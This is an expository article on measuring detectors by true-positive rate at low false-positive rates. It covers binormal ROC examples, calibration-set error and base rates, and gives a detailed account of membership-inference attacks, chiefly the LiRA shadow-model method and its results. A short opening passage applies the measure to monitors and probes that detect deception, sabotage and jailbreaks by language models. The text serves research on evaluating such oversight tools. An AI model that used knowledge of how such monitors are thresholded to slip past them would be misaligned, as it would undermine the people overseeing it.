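# True-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate as a standard for AI detectors

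## How the number is computed and why it can differ from AUC

True-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate is the share of true cases that an automated detector catches when its false alarms are held to a chosen limit. The operator sets this limit first, for example at one in every hundred innocent items or one in every thousand. Papers write the measure at these two limits as "TPR at 1% FPR" and "TPR at 0.1% FPR".

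The detectors discussed here all involve machine-learning models. Membership-inference attacks are meant to determine whether a record was in a model's training data. AI-text detectors are meant to determine whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Newer detectors aim to catch deception and sabotage by language models, as well as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Some of these newer detectors are probes, small classifiers that take as input a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). "Monitor" is a looser term for any system that scores a model's inputs, outputs or actions to flag some of them.

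Researchers used to grade such detectors mainly by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) urged a switch to the TPR at a low FPR, because AUC averages over error rates that no practical attacker would accept. The possible gap between the two numbers can be calculated, and a small example is enough to define the terms.

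### Scores, thresholds and the curve

Take fifteen items, five of them true cases and ten innocent. The innocent ones are the negatives. The detector gives each item a score, which ought to be higher for true cases:

- negatives: 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.20, 0.26, 0.34, 0.47, 0.81
- true cases: 0.30, 0.52, 0.66, 0.88, 0.95

The operator has to pick a threshold, and the detector flags every item that scores above it. At a threshold of 0.50, it flags four of the five true cases, for a true-positive rate (TPR, or recall) of 80%, and one of the ten negatives, for a false-positive rate (FPR) of 10%. These two rates are the operating point for that threshold. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the TPR and the share of negatives left unflagged, is 85% here, compared with 50% for guessing. Raising the threshold to 0.85 lowers the TPR to 40% and the FPR to 0%, while lowering it to 0.25 raises the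 TPR to 100% and the FPR to 40%.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds, and the AUC, which some papers write AUROC, is the area beneath it. The same area can be computed by pairing every true case with every negative and finding the share of pairs in which the true case has the higher score, counting a tie as half. *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* (Colak, Mutlu and colleagues, 2012) gives this as the usual estimate when nothing is known about the shape of the score distribution. In the example, the true case scores higher in 45 of the 50 pairs, so the AUC is 0.90. AUC is therefore the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random negative.

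AUC is the average TPR over every FPR from 0% to 100%, but an operator who can tolerate only one false alarm in a thousand will only use FPRs of 0.1% or less. AUC is still useful because it needs no threshold, does not depend on how many positive cases the test set contains, and, as the 2024 review *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* points out, stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores.

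### Setting the threshold

To report a TPR at an FPR of α, a researcher needs a threshold that only a fraction α of negatives exceed. Researchers usually score a set of negatives, called the calibration set, and use the (1 − α) quantile of those scores as the threshold. With 1,000 calibration negatives and α = 1%, the threshold is about the tenth-highest score. For deception detectors, the calibration set may consist of control transcripts, which are ordinary honest responses from the model.

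Write $F_0$ for the cumulative distribution of the negatives' scores and $F_1$ for that of the true cases. Then the whole ROC curve is

$$\text{TPR}(\alpha) = 1 - F_1\big(F_0^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big).$$

The inner part, $F_0^{-1}(1-\alpha)$, is the threshold, and the rest of the formula gives the share of true cases that score above it. Choosing the threshold requires no true cases, which is convenient where real examples of deception or sabotage are scarce.

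The α here is the nominal FPR. The realised FPR is the share of new negatives that the detector flags. The two differ when the calibration set is too small to estimate the quantile precisely or when the new negatives do not resemble those in the calibration set. Only the small-sample effect can be calculated in general, as shown below.

### Three detectors with an AUC of 0.99

Suppose the scores follow normal distributions, with mean $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$ for true cases and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ for negatives. Statisticians call this the binormal model. Hughes (2020), in *On the Binormal Predictive Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, writes its ROC curve as

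$$\text{TPR} = \Phi\big(a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})\big), \qquad a = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma_1}, \quad b = \frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The AUC has a closed form too:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2}}\right).$$

The AUC depends on only one combination of the four parameters, so many different curves can have the same AUC. An AUC of 0.99, which most readers would consider excellent, requires the gap between the means to be 2.33 times $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2}$. That gap is 3.29 if both standard deviations are 1, and 5.20 if one is 2 and the other is 1.

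At an FPR of 0.1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.001)$ is −3.09. If the positives and negatives are equally spread, $a$ = 3.29 and $b$ = 1, so the TPR is Φ(3.29 − 3.09) = Φ(0.20), or 58%. If the positives are spread twice as widely as the negatives, $a$ = 2.60 and $b$ = 0.5, and the TPR is Φ(1.06), or 85%. If the negatives are spread twice as widely as the positives, $a$ = 5.20 and $b$ = 2, and the TPR is Φ(−0.98), or 16%.

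| Detector (AUC 0.99 each) | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cases spread twice as widely | 97.5% | 92% | 85% | 77% |
| Equal spreads | 97.8% | 83% | 58% | 33% |
| Negatives spread twice as widely | 99.6% | 71% | 16% | 1.3% |

A threshold that only one negative in a thousand exceeds has to be 3.09 standard deviations above the negatives' mean. When the negatives' standard deviation is 2, that distance is 6.18, which puts the threshold above the average true case at 5.20. Most true cases therefore fall below the threshold and the TPR is only 16%, even though nearly all true cases outscore nearly all negatives. At an FPR of 10% the same detector is the best of the three, which makes up for the area it loses at lower FPRs. FPRs below 0.1% also take up only a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so a detector's performance there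 can change its AUC by at most 0.001.

This is also why ROC plots in this literature have logarithmic axes. On linear axes, the three curves all run close to the top left corner and are hard to tell apart, because FPRs below 1% occupy only the first hundredth of the width. A logarithmic FPR axis gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much room as the range from 10% to 100%, which separates the curves. Carlini and colleagues ask authors to publish the full curve on logarithmic scales and treat the TPR at a single FPR as an optional summary. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) plots one pair of ROC curves with both kinds of axis for the same purpose.

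When the negatives have the wider spread, the curve dips below the diagonal at its far left end, where the detector does worse than random flagging. Hughes gives the crossing point, which for the detector in the last row of the table is at an FPR of about one in ten million. Nobody will run a monitor at that FPR, but the curve's shape explains why the TPR drops so quickly as the FPR decreases toward it.

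AUC can also rank two detectors in the opposite order from TPR at a low FPR. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated two scores whose negatives both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The true cases have mean 1 under both scores, but their variance is 1 under the first (narrow) score and 6 under the second (wide) score. By the formulas above, the narrow score has the higher AUC, 0.76 against 0.65. But at an FPR of 1%, the narrow score catches 9% of true cases and the wide score catches 29%. Tong and colleagues likewise recommend the wide score to anyone who wants an FPR below 5%.

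The binormal model is convenient, but according to the 2024 review, real scores do not follow it, especially in small samples. Colak and colleagues found in simulations that fitting it to skewed scores biased both the curve and the AUC. The three detectors show that an AUC of 0.99 is compatible with almost any TPR at 0.1% FPR, but a real detector's TPR at that FPR has to be measured by counting the texts it flags, not estimated from normal curves fitted to its scores.

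### The best possible test at a given FPR

An item's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing such an item among true cases divided by the probability of seeing it among innocent ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, of all tests that keep the FPR at or below α, the one that flags the items with the highest likelihood ratios has the highest TPR. Every kind of item that a test flags adds some true positives and some false positives, so the best test starts with the kinds that add the most true positives per false positive.

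Tong and colleagues build classifiers on this principle. An ordinary classifier minimises overall error, which weights misses and false alarms by how common the two groups are. Theirs caps one kind of error, either misses or false alarms, and minimises the other. In their cancer example, they cap missed cancers and accept that some healthy patients will be falsely diagnosed. Reporting TPR at a fixed FPR therefore means choosing to cap false alarms rather than misses.

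For the detector with widely spread negatives, the likelihood ratio rises with the score up to about 6.9 and then falls, because the highest scores belong mostly to negatives. By the lemma, the best test at 0.1% FPR would therefore flag scores from roughly 6.15 to 7.72 and ignore anything higher. It would catch 16.6% of true cases, compared with 16.4% for a simple threshold. The weak result is almost entirely due to the overlap between the scores of positives and negatives, so only a better score would help much. In practice the exact likelihood ratio is rarely available, and Carlini and colleagues had to approximate it for their attack.

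### Where the base rate comes in

An operator looking at a flagged item wants to know how likely it is to be a true case. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases, and it depends on the base rate, the share of true cases among everything screened:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{base rate}\times\text{TPR}}{\text{base rate}\times\text{TPR} + (1-\text{base rate})\times\text{FPR}}.$$

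The TPR is a fraction of the true cases alone and the FPR a fraction of the negatives alone, so neither depends on the ratio of true cases to negatives. Precision does, because it is calculated from both groups. In the fifteen-item example, the threshold of 0.50 flags four true cases and one negative, a precision of 80%. With a hundred times as many negatives and the same spread of scores, the detector flags four true cases and a hundred negatives, so precision falls below 4% while the TPR and FPR stay the same.

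This is the main reason to report a TPR at a fixed FPR when nobody knows the base rate, and Carlini and colleagues give the same reason for preferring the ROC curve to a precision–recall curve. Written in terms of odds, the formula also shows that a flag multiplies the odds of a true case by TPR/FPR, so if two detectors run at the same FPR, the one with the higher TPR has the higher precision at every base rate. Summary measures that include precision can rank two classifiers differently when only the base rate changes. Brabec and colleagues show this for the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and for the area under the precision–recall curve.

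An operator cannot tell from a TPR of 58% at an FPR of 0.1% whether most alarms will be real, because that also depends on the base rate. Brabec and colleagues advise accounting for the base rate with a formula rather than discarding test items until the test set has the expected mixture. They tried both methods on an image classifier that had to find one kind of lizard among ImageNet's photographs, where one image in a thousand showed it. To imitate a base rate of one in a hundred, they discarded negatives at random until 5,000 images remained, and repeated this thirty times. The precision–recall curves varied widely from one draw to the next. Keeping every negative and adjusting the base rate in the formula avoids that extra noise.

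### How many negatives a low FPR needs

Ten false alarms among 1,000 negatives give an observed FPR of 1%. If the negatives are independent, the number of false alarms follows a binomial distribution, and the 95% interval for the true FPR runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. One false alarm among 1,000 gives an observed FPR of 0.1%, with an interval from about 0.003% to 0.56%, so the upper end is around 200 times the lower. With no false alarms among 1,000, the interval still extends to 0.37%.

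The precision of a measured FPR depends far more on the number of false alarms observed than on the number of negatives. The relative error is roughly one over the square root of the number of false alarms. To get within 50% of the true value 95% of the time, a test needs enough negatives to produce about 15 false alarms on average. That is about 1,500 negatives for an FPR of 1%, 15,000 for 0.1%, and 1.5 million for 0.001%. Berlin and Saxe (2016), in *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples*, did the exact binomial calculation for malware scanners with the same tolerance. They concluded that FPRs between 0.001% and 0.1% require about a million benign files, a figure that must come from the low end of the range. Brabec and colleagues consider even 10,000 negatives too few for an FPR of 0.1%, since the estimate then rests on about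 ten false alarms.

Small test sets also tend to make a detector look better than it is. If the true FPR is 0.1% and the test has 1,000 negatives, the chance of seeing no false alarms is 37% and the chance of seeing two or more is 26%, so the test understates the FPR more often than it overstates it. The estimate is still right on average, because the overestimates are larger. Berlin and Saxe saw this effect with their own malware detector, whose ROC curve looked better at low FPRs on a smaller validation set than on 1.3 million files.

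Errors in the measured FPR directly affect precision. Brabec and colleagues give the example of a classifier with a TPR of 60% ± 6 percentage points and an FPR of 0.1% ± 0.05 percentage points. The FPR margin is small in absolute terms but is half of the measured value. At the least favourable base rate, precision could be anywhere between 34% and 66%.

### The error in the threshold itself

So far we have assumed a fixed threshold and measured its FPR on test data. Papers usually choose the threshold from data too, and if a paper uses the same negatives to set the threshold and report the FPR, the reported FPR is 1% by construction. The uncertainty is then in the threshold, and therefore also in the TPR.

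The distribution of this error can be calculated exactly. Each calibration score has some share of the whole population of negatives scoring above it. For continuous scores, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A threshold at the k-th largest of n calibration scores therefore has a true FPR equal to the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution whatever the detector. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses this result, taken from earlier work, to examine how far off the FPR can be when the threshold comes from a single calibration set.

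With n = 1,000 and k = 10 (a nominal 1% FPR), the true FPR averages 1.0%, but its central 95% range is about 0.5% to 1.7%. With k = 1 (a nominal 0.1%), the range is 0.0025% to 0.37%. In general, the relative spread is about 1/√(nα), where nα is the expected number of calibration negatives above the threshold. Bates and colleagues remark that the true FPR can easily exceed 1.5% at a nominal 1%, even with 1,600 calibration points. Under the Beta distribution, the chance of this is about 3%.

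How much this variation in the true FPR changes the TPR depends on how steep the ROC curve is at that point. With a nominal 1% FPR set from 1,000 negatives, the range of true FPRs corresponds to TPRs from 76% to 88% for the equal-spread detector in the earlier table, and from 51% to 83% for the detector with widely spread negatives. The second range spans over thirty points for the same detector, population and procedure, purely because of chance differences in which negatives are drawn for calibration.

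A threshold set for a 1% FPR can have a higher true FPR, because the quantile method keeps the FPR near α only on average over many possible calibration sets, and an operator has just one. Tong and colleagues generated 1,000 data sets with about 500 negatives each and set the threshold on each so that at most 5% of those negatives exceeded it. The true FPR was above 5% in about half of the data sets, and cross-validation did no better.

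Their remedy is to raise the threshold to the lowest calibration score that keeps the probability of the true FPR exceeding α at or below δ. For 1,000 negatives, α = 1% and δ = 5%, the binomial sum puts the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. The average FPR drops to 0.5%, and the TPR drops from 83% to about 76% for the equal-spread detector and from 71% to about 52% for the one with widely spread negatives. The method needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) negatives, because with fewer, even the highest calibration score is too low to meet this condition. With δ = 5%, the minimum is 59 negatives for an FPR of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

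This protection applies only if α is chosen in advance. Researchers who choose an operating point after seeing the curve need a bound that holds at all thresholds simultaneously. Bates and colleagues provide one, but it is noticeably weaker. With 1,000 calibration negatives and 90% confidence, a threshold at the highest calibration score has a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the bound guarantees only that the rate is below about 0.46%.

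These bounds all assume that the calibration negatives are independent draws from the same population as the negatives the detector will later process. Tong and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of their method. A thousand messages from ten users carry less information about the false-positive rate than a thousand messages from a thousand users. If a new kind of benign traffic appears, the false-positive rate can exceed the bound however many old negatives were used to set the threshold.

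## Membership inference: the 2021 case for low false-positive rates

Membership inference is working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trains a model on the records of its cancer patients and lets outsiders query it, an outsider who can tell that someone's record was in the training data learns that this person had cancer. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) brought the idea to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They attacked classifiers from commercial training services such as Google's and Amazon's, using only the models' answers to queries, and their data included hospital discharge records. Geneticists had met the problem earlier. In *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018) recount how a similar attack on published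 gene-study statistics led the US National Institutes of Health to take such statistics off public websites.

Developers also run these attacks on their own models to estimate how much the models leak, so a misleading measure of an attack's success also misleads them about privacy. Here, members of the training set are the true cases, non-members are the negatives, and a false positive is a wrong claim that a record was in the training data.

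### The game and its usual score

Carlini and colleagues, writing in December 2021, define the task as a game between a challenger and an adversary:

1. The challenger draws a training set from some distribution of records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads they pick a record from the training set, and on tails they draw a new record that is not in it.
3. The challenger hands the record and its correct label to the adversary.
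4. The adversary, who can query the model and draw more records from the same distribution, guesses whether the record was in the training set.

The share of games the adversary wins is the attack's balanced accuracy, and many earlier papers reported little else. In practice, the adversary computes a score for each record, so an attack has an ROC curve rather than just a single accuracy.

The fair coin is a simplification. Carlini and colleagues adapted their game partly from *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020), where the coin comes up "member" with a probability p that can be far below one half. In that paper's example, the members are patients admitted to a hospital during an epidemic and the non-members are everyone else in the city. The paper therefore measures attacks by precision at an assumed p, together with the gap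 between TPR and FPR.

Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already complained that papers left out the false-positive rate. They reproduced an attack on an image classifier with 87% precision and 88% recall, and found that it also flagged 64% of the non-members. The precision looked high only because the test data held five members for every non-member, so flagging every record would have given 83%. With that ratio reversed, the precision of the same attack fell to 21%. They pointed out that researchers in intrusion detection routinely report false alarms for this reason.

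They then looked for an attack with both high accuracy and few false alarms, mostly failed to find one, and concluded that membership inference was much harder than the literature suggested. Carlini and colleagues dropped the demand for high accuracy. They considered an attack successful even if it identified only a handful of people, as long as those identifications were reliable.

### Two attacks with equal accuracy

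They make the case with two imaginary attacks. Attack A always gives the right answer for a known 0.1% of people and is no better than a coin flip for everyone else. Attack B gives the right answer 50.05% of the time for anyone. The accuracy of A is

$$0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.5 = 0.5005,$$

the same as that of B. Yet an attacker with B has learned next to nothing about anybody, while with A one person in a thousand has lost their privacy completely.

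AUC does not separate the two attacks much better. If attack A gives its top scores to 0.1% of the members and random scores to all other records, a random member outscores a random non-member 50.05% of the time. If the attack also recognises the non-members in its known subset, the figure is 50.1%. The paper's figure of about 51% is too high on either reading, but its argument still holds because the true value is even closer to chance.

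The TPR at a low FPR separates the two attacks, but only if the FPR is low enough. Attack A catches 0.1% of members with no false positives. To reach a higher FPR, it has to flag some of the remaining records at random, which adds members and non-members at the same rate. At an FPR of 0.001%, it catches 0.101% of members, about a hundred times what random flagging would catch. At 0.1% it catches 0.2%, which is twice chance, and at 1% it catches 1.1%, a difference from chance that is easy to miss in a results table. Attack B stays within a fraction of a percent of chance at every FPR. The FPR therefore has to be small compared with the fraction of members who are fully exposed, which is a reason to measure at FPRs as low as 0.001%.

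Balanced accuracy is also flawed because it gives both kinds of error equal weight. An attacker trying to extract training data from a model can use membership inference to tell real training examples from plausible examples the model invented. A miss only leaves some data hidden, but a false positive adds an invented example to the findings and makes all of them less trustworthy.

### The loss-threshold attack

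A real attack, by Yeom and colleagues (2018), shows the same failure. It flags every record on which the classifier's loss is below a threshold. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a record with a low loss is more likely to be a member.

Carlini and colleagues tested the loss-threshold attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on 25,000 of the images and kept another 25,000 as non-members. They used the usual techniques against overfitting, so the network classified 92% of unseen images correctly. The attack had a balanced accuracy of 60%. From this number alone, a reader might well think that the network leaks a worrying amount.

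But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the loss-threshold attack most confidently claims are members, it was right only 48% of the time. The paper calls this worse than guessing, but 1% is only about 500 images, so 48% is within sampling error of 50% and "no better than guessing" is a safer description. Among the 1% with the highest loss, the attack was always right that the images were not members. It is therefore good at showing that someone's data was *not* used, which is seldom a breach of privacy. An attack that was good at identifying members instead could have the same balanced accuracy and would be far more dangerous.

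The ROC curve shows that the attack does no better than random flagging at any FPR below 20%, and its TPR is 0% at an FPR of 0.1%. Its accuracy and AUC come from the part of the curve where it flags a large share of non-members.

### What they took from computer security

Carlini and colleagues do not present the measure as new. They write that low false-positive rates are a common design target in computer security, and they cite six papers from 1998 to 2017 on spam, malware, network intrusion and spearphishing (phishing emails written for a particular victim).

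*Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) gives the clearest reason for the practice. The study used about 370 million emails from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, collected over nearly four years, of which fewer than ten were known spearphishing attacks. An FPR of 0.1% would have meant 370,000 false alarms. Ho and colleagues wanted about ten false alarms a day, or roughly 14,000 over the whole period, which is an FPR of 0.004%. Their detector stayed within this limit and found all but one of the attacks that the laboratory knew had succeeded, plus two that nobody had noticed.

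The other papers are less strict. Kolter and Maloof (2006), in *Learning to detect and classify malicious executables in the wild*, summarised their main comparison with an AUC of 0.996. They then tested the detectors on 291 malicious programs found later, and the best one detected 98% of them at a nominal FPR of 5%, which is fifty times the limit in most of the comparisons by Carlini and colleagues. Metsis, Androutsopoulos and Paliouras (2006), in *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes*, compared spam filters by plotting full ROC curves. All of these papers consider the two error rates separately.

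The reason for limiting the FPR also differs between security and privacy. A security team has to review its alarms, so the FPR it can tolerate depends on the volume of traffic and the number of analysts. A membership-inference attacker has no such workload, but needs a low FPR to be sure about the individual they have picked out.

### How the likelihood-ratio attack works

The paper's own attack, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to two hypotheses, that the model's training set included the record and that it did not. Computing the exact likelihood ratio would require the probability of every possible trained network under both hypotheses, which nobody can calculate. Carlini and colleagues instead reduce the network to one number, its confidence in the correct label of the record under attack, and estimate the distribution of that number under each hypothesis.

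The attacker trains many models, called shadow models, on random subsets of data like the target's. For a given record, half of the shadow models have it in their training set (the "in" models) and half do not (the "out" models). Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models, but used them to train a single classifier to separate members from non-members. LiRA uses them to measure how each record affects a model. Most of the experiments used 256 shadow models, and the same set works for every record because each record is in a different half of them. One CIFAR-10 model took six minutes to train, so a full set takes about a day.

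**Logit scaling.** Each shadow model gives the correct label a probability p. For records that the model classifies well, these probabilities bunch up just below 1, and their distribution is far from normal. The attacker therefore converts them to

$$\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This spreads out the values crowded near 1, so 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.9999 becomes 9.2. The transformed values for one record are roughly normally distributed.

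The attacker fits one Gaussian to the scaled confidences from the "in" models and another to those from the "out" models, using the mean and variance of each set. This gives four numbers per record, $\mu_{\text{in}}$, $\sigma_{\text{in}}^2$, $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}^2$.

**The ratio.** The attacker queries the target model on the record, converts its confidence to $\phi_{\text{obs}}$, and computes

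$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\phi_{\text{obs}} \mid \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2))}{p(\phi_{\text{obs}} \mid \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2))}.$$

The attack's score is $\Lambda$. A large $\Lambda$ means the target model behaves much more like the models trained on the record than like those trained without it.

The attacker fits Gaussians mainly to reach low FPRs. With 128 "out" models, the attacker has 128 examples of how a model behaves without the record, too few to show directly what would happen once in a thousand times. In concurrent work, Ye and colleagues compared the target's loss with the observed "out" losses, so with N shadow models their test cannot aim for an FPR below 1/N. A fitted Gaussian extends beyond the observed values, which lets the attacker estimate thresholds for lower FPRs.

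The attack uses the Gaussians only to compute the score. Carlini and colleagues then counted how many members and non-members scored above each threshold, so a poor fit weakens the attack but does not inflate its reported TPR.

The version described so far has a practical drawback. The "in" models must have the record in their training data, so the attacker can train them only after learning which record is of interest. In the offline variant the attacker trains only "out" models, in advance, and asks how unusual the target's confidence would be for a model without the record:

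$$\Lambda_{\text{offline}} = 1 - \Pr[Z > \phi_{\text{obs}}], \qquad Z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2).$$

This costs surprisingly little. On CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1%, the offline attack catches 7.1% of members and the full attack 8.4%.

Both figures were obtained by also querying the target on altered copies of the image. Networks often train on mirrored and slightly shifted copies as well as the original, so those copies can also reveal membership. With the original image alone, the full attack has a TPR of 5.6%. Adding the mirror image raises this to 7.5%, and using 18 copies raises it to 8.4%. Using all 162 possible copies is no better than using 18.

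### Why the difficulty of each record matters

The loss-threshold attack applies one threshold to every record, even though some records are easier to classify than others. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and plotted the losses for individual images. Some images have a low loss even in models that never trained on them, while others have a high loss that becomes much lower when the model has trained on them.

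In an invented example, "out" models have an average scaled confidence of 6 on an easy image of a typical ship, and "in" models average 6.5. On an odd photograph, the averages are −1 and 4. All standard deviations are 1. If the target model scores 8 on the ship and 4 on the odd photograph, which correspond to probabilities of 99.97% and 98.2%, the loss-threshold attack ranks the ship as the likelier member because its loss is lower. But the likelihood ratio for the ship is only 2.4, since a model trained without it would also be very confident. The ratio for the odd photograph is about 270,000.

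Adjusting the score for each image's difficulty matters more than anything else about the attack at a low FPR, because the threshold must exceed nearly all non-members' scores. With 25,000 non-members and an FPR of 0.1%, only 25 may score above it. If the score depends only on the loss, with lower losses scoring higher, the highest-scoring non-members are the easiest images. A threshold strict enough to exclude them identifies only the very easiest members and misses strange images that the network has memorised, because their loss never gets that low. After the adjustment, easy images score closer to the middle and memorised ones score highest. The adjustment matters less at an FPR of 30% or 40%, because many non-members can be recognised by their high loss alone.

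Carlini and colleagues started from the loss-threshold attack and added the parts of LiRA one by one, measuring the TPR on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1%. Logit scaling and multiple queries together raised it from 0.0% to 0.1%, which is what random flagging achieves. A separate threshold for each image, estimated from "in" and "out" models, raised it to 1.7%. The other parts helped only after that: logit scaling brought the TPR to 1.9%, the Gaussians to 5.6% and the extra queries to 8.4%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the individual thresholds gave 7.4% and the complete attack 27.6%. Logit scaling lowered the TPR there to 2.8% until the Gaussians were added, so the effects of the parts are not simply additive.

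### The attacks compared

Carlini and colleagues re-implemented eight earlier attacks and ran them on the same models. Besides the attacks already described, they tested Merlin, an attack by Jayaraman and colleagues that adds noise to a record and measures how the loss changes, and an attack by Song and Mittal that uses a separate threshold for each class. Sablayrolles and colleagues, and later Watson and colleagues, had adjusted the loss for each record's difficulty, but without fitting Gaussians. Long and colleagues had attacked only outliers, the records least like any others.

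| Attack | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.001% FPR | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-10: balanced accuracy | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.001% FPR | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues (loss threshold) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 0.0% | 0.3% | 59.6% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 74.5% |
| Jayaraman and colleagues | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.9% |
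| Song and Mittal | 0.0% | 0.1% | 59.5% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 77.3% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 0.1% | 1.7% | 56.3% | 0.8% | 7.4% | 69.1% |
| Long and colleagues | 0.0% | 2.2% | 53.5% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 54.5% |
| Watson and colleagues | 0.1% | 1.3% | 59.1% | 0.9% | 5.4% | 70.1% |
| LiRA | 2.2% | 8.4% | 63.8% | 11.2% | 27.6% | 82.6% |

Ranking the earlier attacks by accuracy nearly reverses their ranking by TPR at 0.1% FPR. The loss-threshold attack has the highest balanced accuracy of those listed on CIFAR-100, 78.0%, but identifies no members at 0.1% FPR. The attack of Long and colleagues has the lowest accuracy on both datasets, yet at 0.1% FPR it identifies the most members of any earlier attack on CIFAR-10 and the third most on CIFAR-100.

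The attack's accuracy is low because Carlini and colleagues applied it only to the 10% of images farthest from their nearest neighbours. Even perfect answers on those images and coin flips on the rest would give a balanced accuracy of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%, slightly above the measured 53.5% and 54.5%. The attack is a real example of attack A, with a larger exposed group and some mistakes. But its TPR at an FPR of 0.001% is also 0.0%. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to its use of cubic splines, flexible curves that easily become inaccurate when they extend the loss distribution beyond the observed values.

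LiRA comes first in every column, but the paper's headline claim that it is ten times more powerful at low FPRs needs some qualification. At 0.001% FPR, it identifies roughly twenty times as many members as the best earlier attack on CIFAR-10 and twelve times as many on CIFAR-100. At 0.1% FPR, it identifies a little under four times as many on both. On WikiText-103, a text dataset used to train a small language model, LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR was 1.4%, against 1.1% for the best earlier attack, and its balanced accuracy was slightly lower than that of the attack by Sablayrolles and colleagues.

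The 0.001% columns are also based on very few false positives. With 25,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.001% corresponds to a quarter of a false positive per run, or two to three in total across the ten runs Carlini and colleagues made of each attack. A reasonable estimate at this FPR needs about 1.5 million negatives (see the previous section). The 0.1% columns are much more reliable because they allow 25 false positives per run.

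At 0.1% FPR on CIFAR-10, a flag from LiRA multiplies the odds of membership by 84. If half the candidates are members, about 99% of the flagged ones are members. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, precision falls to 46%, which is too low to support an accusation against any particular candidate. At 0.001% FPR, precision at this lower base rate would be 96%, if the measured TPR of 2.2% is right.

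Several smaller experiments in the paper also compare AUC with the TPR at a low FPR. Versions of LiRA that use different functions of the model's confidence all have AUCs between 68% and 72%, but their TPRs at low FPRs differ by orders of magnitude. Giving the attacker access to the model's gradients or using a separate threshold for each class raises the AUC but doesn't change the TPR at low FPRs. When the attacker trains shadow models on images from a different source than the target model's, the TPR falls, as expected, but the AUC rises considerably. Carlini and colleagues had no explanation for the rise.

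### Which records are exposed

The attack catches 8.4% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. To find out which ones, Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to the CIFAR-10 training set and measured the gap between the "in" and "out" confidences for each image, relative to their spread. The gap was near zero for most ordinary CIFAR-10 images, somewhat larger for pictures of the same kinds of object from another source, and far larger for images with random wrong labels, because a model is unlikely to label a picture of a frog as a truck unless it trained on that picture with that label.

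Long and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2018. They picked 16 images of handwritten digits out of 20,000 and could infer their membership with 93% precision in about three quarters of the models they attacked, none of which was overfitted. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) again found that outliers are the vulnerable records in models that generalise well.

The older view that a model leaks only as much as it overfits is roughly true for averages, but results at low FPRs count against it. In the experiments of Carlini and colleagues, the AUC followed the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. At low FPRs, however, their CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack than their ImageNet models, even though the CIFAR-10 models classified 90% of new images correctly and the ImageNet models only 65%. They also found pairs of CIFAR-10 models with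 the same gap in which one model was a hundred times more vulnerable than the other.

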